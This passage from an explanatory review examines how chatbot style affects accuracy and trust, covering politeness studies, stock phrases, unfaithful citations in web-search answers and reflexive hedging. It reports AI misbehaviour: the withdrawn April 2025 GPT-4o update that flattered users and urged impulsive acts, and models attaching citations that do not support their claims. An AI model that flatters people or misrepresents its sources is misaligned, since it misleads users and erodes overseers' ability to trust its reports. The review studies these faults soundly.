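Politeness may make readers more alert to a chatbot's errors. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and found that those with a polite chatbot were less susceptible to its invented answers. This is close to the opposite of what Liao and Sundar found for a conversational style. Both findings may hold, because a chatbot can be polite without being chatty, and people may find it easier to correct a polite assistant than a brusque one. Nobody has tested that explanation by varying politeness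 and chattiness separately in the same task.

Honest expressions of doubt may be the most useful feature of an answer's style. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In these ratings, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, presumably because they had no other source to consult. With a search engine or an expert available, they could have used the expressions of doubt to decide when to check.

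### What a net loss would look like

Most of these experiments measure only one side of the account. If a better style makes people believe more wrong answers, it may also make them follow more good advice. Suppose that e is the share of answers that are wrong, B is the benefit of acting on a correct answer, and H is the harm of acting on a wrong one. A better style raises the share of correct answers that people act on by c, and the share of wrong answers that they act on by w. The average change in usefulness per answer is then

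(1 − e) × c × B − e × w × H

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a friendlier style raises the share of correct answers that people act on from 80 to 90 per cent and the share of wrong ones from 40 to 60 per cent. If acting on a correct answer brings a benefit B and acting on a wrong one does harm H, the style adds 0.9 × 0.1 × B, or 0.09B, in benefit and 0.1 × 0.2 × H, or 0.02H, in harm. It does more harm than good only if H is more than 4.5 times B, even though it has twice as much effect on wrong answers. If the chatbot were wrong only 3 per cent of the time, H would have to be more than about 16 times B.

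For a question about freezing eggs, the harm and the benefit are both small, and a friendly style is probably worth having. For one about cancer treatment, one wrong answer could outweigh many good ones. A persuasive style also does more harm if it discourages people from checking, because they would then act on more of the wrong answers.

Liao and Sundar's experiment shows only how readers respond to false information, because everything the assistant told them was false. Steyvers and colleagues included both correct and incorrect answers, but they chose unusually hard questions and measured whether readers believed the answers, not whether they acted on them. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgements, which brought the task closer to a real decision, but the disputed training had changed the evidence the chatbot gave as well as its style.

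An experiment could test whether polish makes a chatbot less useful overall by giving people a task where mistakes could lose them money, such as choosing an insurance policy with their own funds. Each person would get the same facts in either a plain or a polished form, with errors about as common as in ordinary use, and could check anything they liked. If the people with polished answers made worse choices overall, and the time they saved didn't make up for it, the polish would have made the chatbot less useful.

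## Habits and faults observed in deployed chatbots

Observing deployed chatbots can show how common a habit is, but seldom what caused it. Researchers usually can't change one feature of an answer and see the effect, as they could in an experiment, because each new version changes many things at once and companies publish little about how they trained it. To learn about accuracy, researchers must also check whether the claims in the answers are true.

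### Stock phrases

Many users have noticed that chatbots like to open with "That's a great question!" and are fond of words such as "delve". Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, counted such phrases in replies from eight models. They gave each model 10,000 prompts in both English and Chinese and searched the 160,000 replies for more than 350 listed phrases. They then combined four measures in a Verbal Tic Index:

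index = 0.3 × T + 0.2 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × S + 0.2 × R

Here T is the share of replies that contain a listed phrase, D is the variety of the vocabulary, S measures flattering openers and formulaic sympathy, and R measures how often phrases recur from one reply to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest index, at 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 the lowest, at 0.295. The average rate of stock phrases was 0.55 in emotional support, but only 0.13 in programming and 0.09 in translation. The rate also roughly doubled over a conversation of 20 turns.

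The researchers had 120 people rate some of the replies from 1 to 5. Gemini scored 3.67 for annoyance and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.78, but their helpfulness scores were much closer, at 4.12 and 4.45. Raters found Gemini slightly more helpful than Grok 4.2, which used far fewer stock phrases. The phrases seem to have irritated people without making the replies much less useful to them. Wu and colleagues report no accuracy scores, although a fifth of the prompts were mathematics problems or programming tasks, where checking would have been fairly easy.

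The index is also a rough measure of habit. Its dictionary includes ordinary words such as "robust" and "furthermore", and the Chinese list counts "I don't know" as false modesty, so a chatbot could raise its score by honestly admitting ignorance. The team did not release the replies, and its October 2026 rewrite of the paper no longer reports these figures. At most, the figures support the weak version of the claim, that chatbots have recognisable default ways of answering, and a comparison with human writing would help to establish even that.

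### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, made such a comparison for one construction, "X rather than Y". They counted it in papers on language processing from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with chatbots, and in papers from 2026, many of which were probably written with a chatbot's help. They also had several models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The models' rates below are for first drafts based on 2019 papers.

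| Writer | Uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Researchers, 2019 | 0.13 |
| Researchers, 2026 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 |

The researchers used "instead of" less often over the same period, so they hadn't begun to draw more contrasts of every kind. GPT-4o's low rate shows that the habit is recent, at least in OpenAI's models.

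Two members of the team labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. One found 1.6 per cent of the 2019 uses annoying and the other found none, compared with 11.5 and 8.3 per cent of the 2026 uses. They had different tastes, since only 19 of the 138 uses that annoyed either of them annoyed both. But a small share of annoying uses adds up over a long text. If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, the chance that a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use is

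1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The median 2026 paper has six uses. With p at 0.115, the chance is 1 − 0.885⁶, or about 52 per cent.

The team bases its conjecture about the cause on this arithmetic. One use of "rather than" that annoyed readers especially often is the disavowal, in which writers decline a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". A disavowal looks careful in a single answer, so judges who compare single answers can reward it, but they never see the tenth one in the same document. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters in public preference datasets and several public reward models favoured the "rather than" construction. In one of those datasets, models had received randomly chosen instructions, and an instruction to be honest made them use the construction more.

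Tülu 3 8B doesn't fit this account well. Its preference data was among the datasets the team examined, but the model used "rather than" no more often at the end of training than after instruction fine-tuning. So judges' preference for the construction isn't always enough to create the habit. The commercial models may have had different preference data or stronger training on it, but outsiders can't inspect either.

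The study doesn't link the habit to accuracy, and a disavowal may well make a paper more accurate by stopping readers from mistaking a guess for a result. Like the count of stock phrases, the study is direct evidence only for the weak version.

### Citations in answers from web search

Citations are more closely tied to accuracy, because a citation implies that the linked page supports the sentence. Voters on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so it matters how often the citations in chatbots' answers support the text. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined ten models that search the web, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, in fields such as medicine, law and personal finance, where good answers need expertise and companies have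 something to sell.

The models gave 112,000 answers, which contained about 1.27 million pairs of a sentence and a cited page. The researchers could retrieve and assess the page in 761,495 of these pairs. They looked for three faults, which they together call "verified misguidance" because the cited pages are real.

| Fault | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| The page's purpose conflicts with the user's need | A promotional page, cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
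| The type of source is unsuitable for the subject | A personal blog, cited for a medical question | 27.1% |
| The sentence is unfaithful to the page | A claim that appears nowhere on the page | 30.6% |

The reported overlaps imply that about 53 per cent of citations had at least one fault. GPT-4o-mini made all the classifications, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on samples of 200.

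An answer with unfaithful citations can still be right. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation was faithful. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100 per cent of their citations were unfaithful. Seo and colleagues measured whether the evidence supports the answer, but didn't test whether the answer is true. But a user who saw only the wording and the links couldn't have told which answers were well supported.

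Seo and colleagues call their rates conservative because many of the pages they couldn't retrieve were on forums, which are often unsuitable sources. That is reasonable for the rate of unsuitable sources, but there is no obvious reason why models would misreport forums more than other pages. They also chose subjects where bad sources are common and harmful, so the rates for everyday questions could be lower.

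Unsuitable sources and unfaithful citations were both common faults, and no model avoided both. Only 8.0 per cent of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3 per cent were unfaithful. For Claude Haiku, 30.1 per cent were to unsuitable sources and 12.3 per cent were unfaithful.

Two of the companies used the same search system with both a reasoning model and a standard one. Perplexity's reasoning model was unfaithful in 18.0 per cent of citations, compared with 34.1 per cent for its standard model. It also gave half as many citations, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because across all ten models unfaithful citations were slightly less common in answers with more citations. xAI's two models differed by no more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the three rates. Neither company's reasoning model chose noticeably more suitable sources than its standard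 model, perhaps because the search system had already selected the pages the model would see.

Differences between companies account for 88 to 96 per cent of the variation between models, depending on the fault. Pairing ten models at random would give about 44 per cent, so the companies do differ. The researchers say the likely reason is the search systems. But each company also trains its models in its own way, and the data can't separate the effects of search and training. They also can't show whether training rewarded including links regardless of what the links contributed, as the middle version of the claim would require.

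Depending on the model, between 71 and 96 per cent of answers contained at least one faulty citation. This is a strict standard, since one faulty citation among a dozen is enough to count. A further 2.1 to 15.5 per cent of each model's citations led to pages that no longer worked. One model cited the official US climate assessment, an excellent source, but readers could not check it because the government address given had closed months earlier.

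### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault's origin is easier to trace when a company withdraws an update and explains why. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions "subtle changes" to how the model responds and says the company hopes users will find it more intuitive. The new version was strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

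OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users can favour agreeable replies. Memory also seemed to contribute in some cases.

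Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still combine to encourage flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.2 points higher than a flattering reply, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.08 points towards flattery. The correction still leads by 0.12 after one change and by 0.04 after two. With all three, flattery leads by 0.04, and training starts to encourage it. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this reversal.

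OpenAI tested the finished version before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

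The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it partly relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up from users will probably get them from test users too. To detect flattery, the company needed a measure that could give a low score to a reply users liked.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural faults, including hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and change how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

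When OpenAI withdrew the update, users got a more balanced model back, so the update clearly caused the fault. It is less certain which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no measurements of what each change did. It has also given no figures for factual accuracy. Still, OpenAI could see its own rewards, and it concluded that rewarding approval had helped to make its chatbot flatter people. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts this effect, and OpenAI's conclusion is the best evidence from a widely used product for the middle version.

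### Written rules about form

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when this happened. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, promises users transparency about the important rules and the reasons for them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules from the February 2025 version, published two months before the faulty update. "Don't be sycophantic" has user-level authority, while "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the lowest level, so other instructions can override it more easily.

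The same version had a section on formatting, which OpenAI summarises as default guidance for making answers clear and usable. Another section described the default style as warm and empathetic. Ibrahim and colleagues linked warmth to more errors in retrained models, so this rule could conflict with the one against sycophancy. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

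Anthropic also trains Claude with a "constitution" of written principles meant to give it traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring how well models follow such documents.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured whether OpenAI's models follow the company's rules, using 596 short test conversations that covered 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

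| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from GPT-4o is large enough to suggest real progress, though some of the rise is due to OpenAI changing the rules after training the older models. The order at the top is less meaningful, because GPT-5 Thinking was grading its own replies and its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to about 12 conversations. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They don't report separate figures for flattery, formatting or uncertainty, and such figures would be very rough with fewer than three conversations per requirement.

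OpenAI also adjusts the form of its models' answers directly, sometimes in opposite directions within months. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o became more enthusiastic with emojis in January 2025, and in March early testers found that it used slightly fewer of them and fewer headings. In March 2026 an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and in May an update to GPT-5.5 Instant cut down on overlong replies and heavy use of bullet points. The company gives no counts from before and after these changes, so users have to rely on its claim that they worked. The adjustments do show that a chatbot's default form is partly a choice its developer can revise, rather than a fixed result of learning to predict text.

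### Hedging by reflex

A correction can have side effects. OpenAI released a version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of the model's replies, but withdrew it in June 2025, less than a week later, because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content.

In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (November 2026) complains that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time constantly add caveats or minor disagreements, even when the right answer is a plain yes or no. Horn's example is a reply in which Claude Opus 5.5 called a claim literally wrong but said that "a weaker version of it is plausible". Horn finds this less bad than GPT-4o's flattery and guesses that developers may have been trying to avoid sycophancy, or that training may have rewarded caveats, perhaps because they sound sophisticated.

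This is one user's impression, from a short post with no data, but it resembles some of what researchers have measured. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no disavowals among the uses of "rather than" they sampled from GPT-4o's papers, while 28 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's uses were disavowals. Wu and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest rate of flattering openers but tends to use hedges such as "I have to be honest". They suspect that its constitution discourages flattery and encourages a thoughtful manner, though they can't test that by comparing finished models. In March 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats, so the company had evidently heard similar complaints.

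Correcting one habit in a chatbot doesn't necessarily cause another. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers after a critical review, it used "rather than" less often and "X, not Y" more often. But Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the model seldom replaced a deleted "rather than" with another contrast, and the two changes mostly happened in different places.

If Horn is right, the hedges are irritating and also make real doubts harder to notice. Suppose half of the claims that users bring to a chatbot are wrong. If it hedges on 90 per cent of the wrong claims and 20 per cent of the right ones, a hedged claim has an 82 per cent chance of being wrong, and the user has good reason to recheck it. If it hedges on 80 per cent of the right ones as well, that chance falls to 53 per cent, and the user learns almost nothing from the hedge. Steyvers and colleagues found that expressions of doubt helped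 readers judge answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, and hedging by reflex would break that match.

An experimenter could easily test this impression by giving a chatbot some claims that are true as stated and others that need correction, and comparing how often it qualifies each kind. Running the same claims through models released before and after the GPT-4o episode would show whether hedging on the true ones has increased. To find out whether training against sycophancy caused any increase, a developer would have to train two copies of one model and penalize flattery in only one of them.
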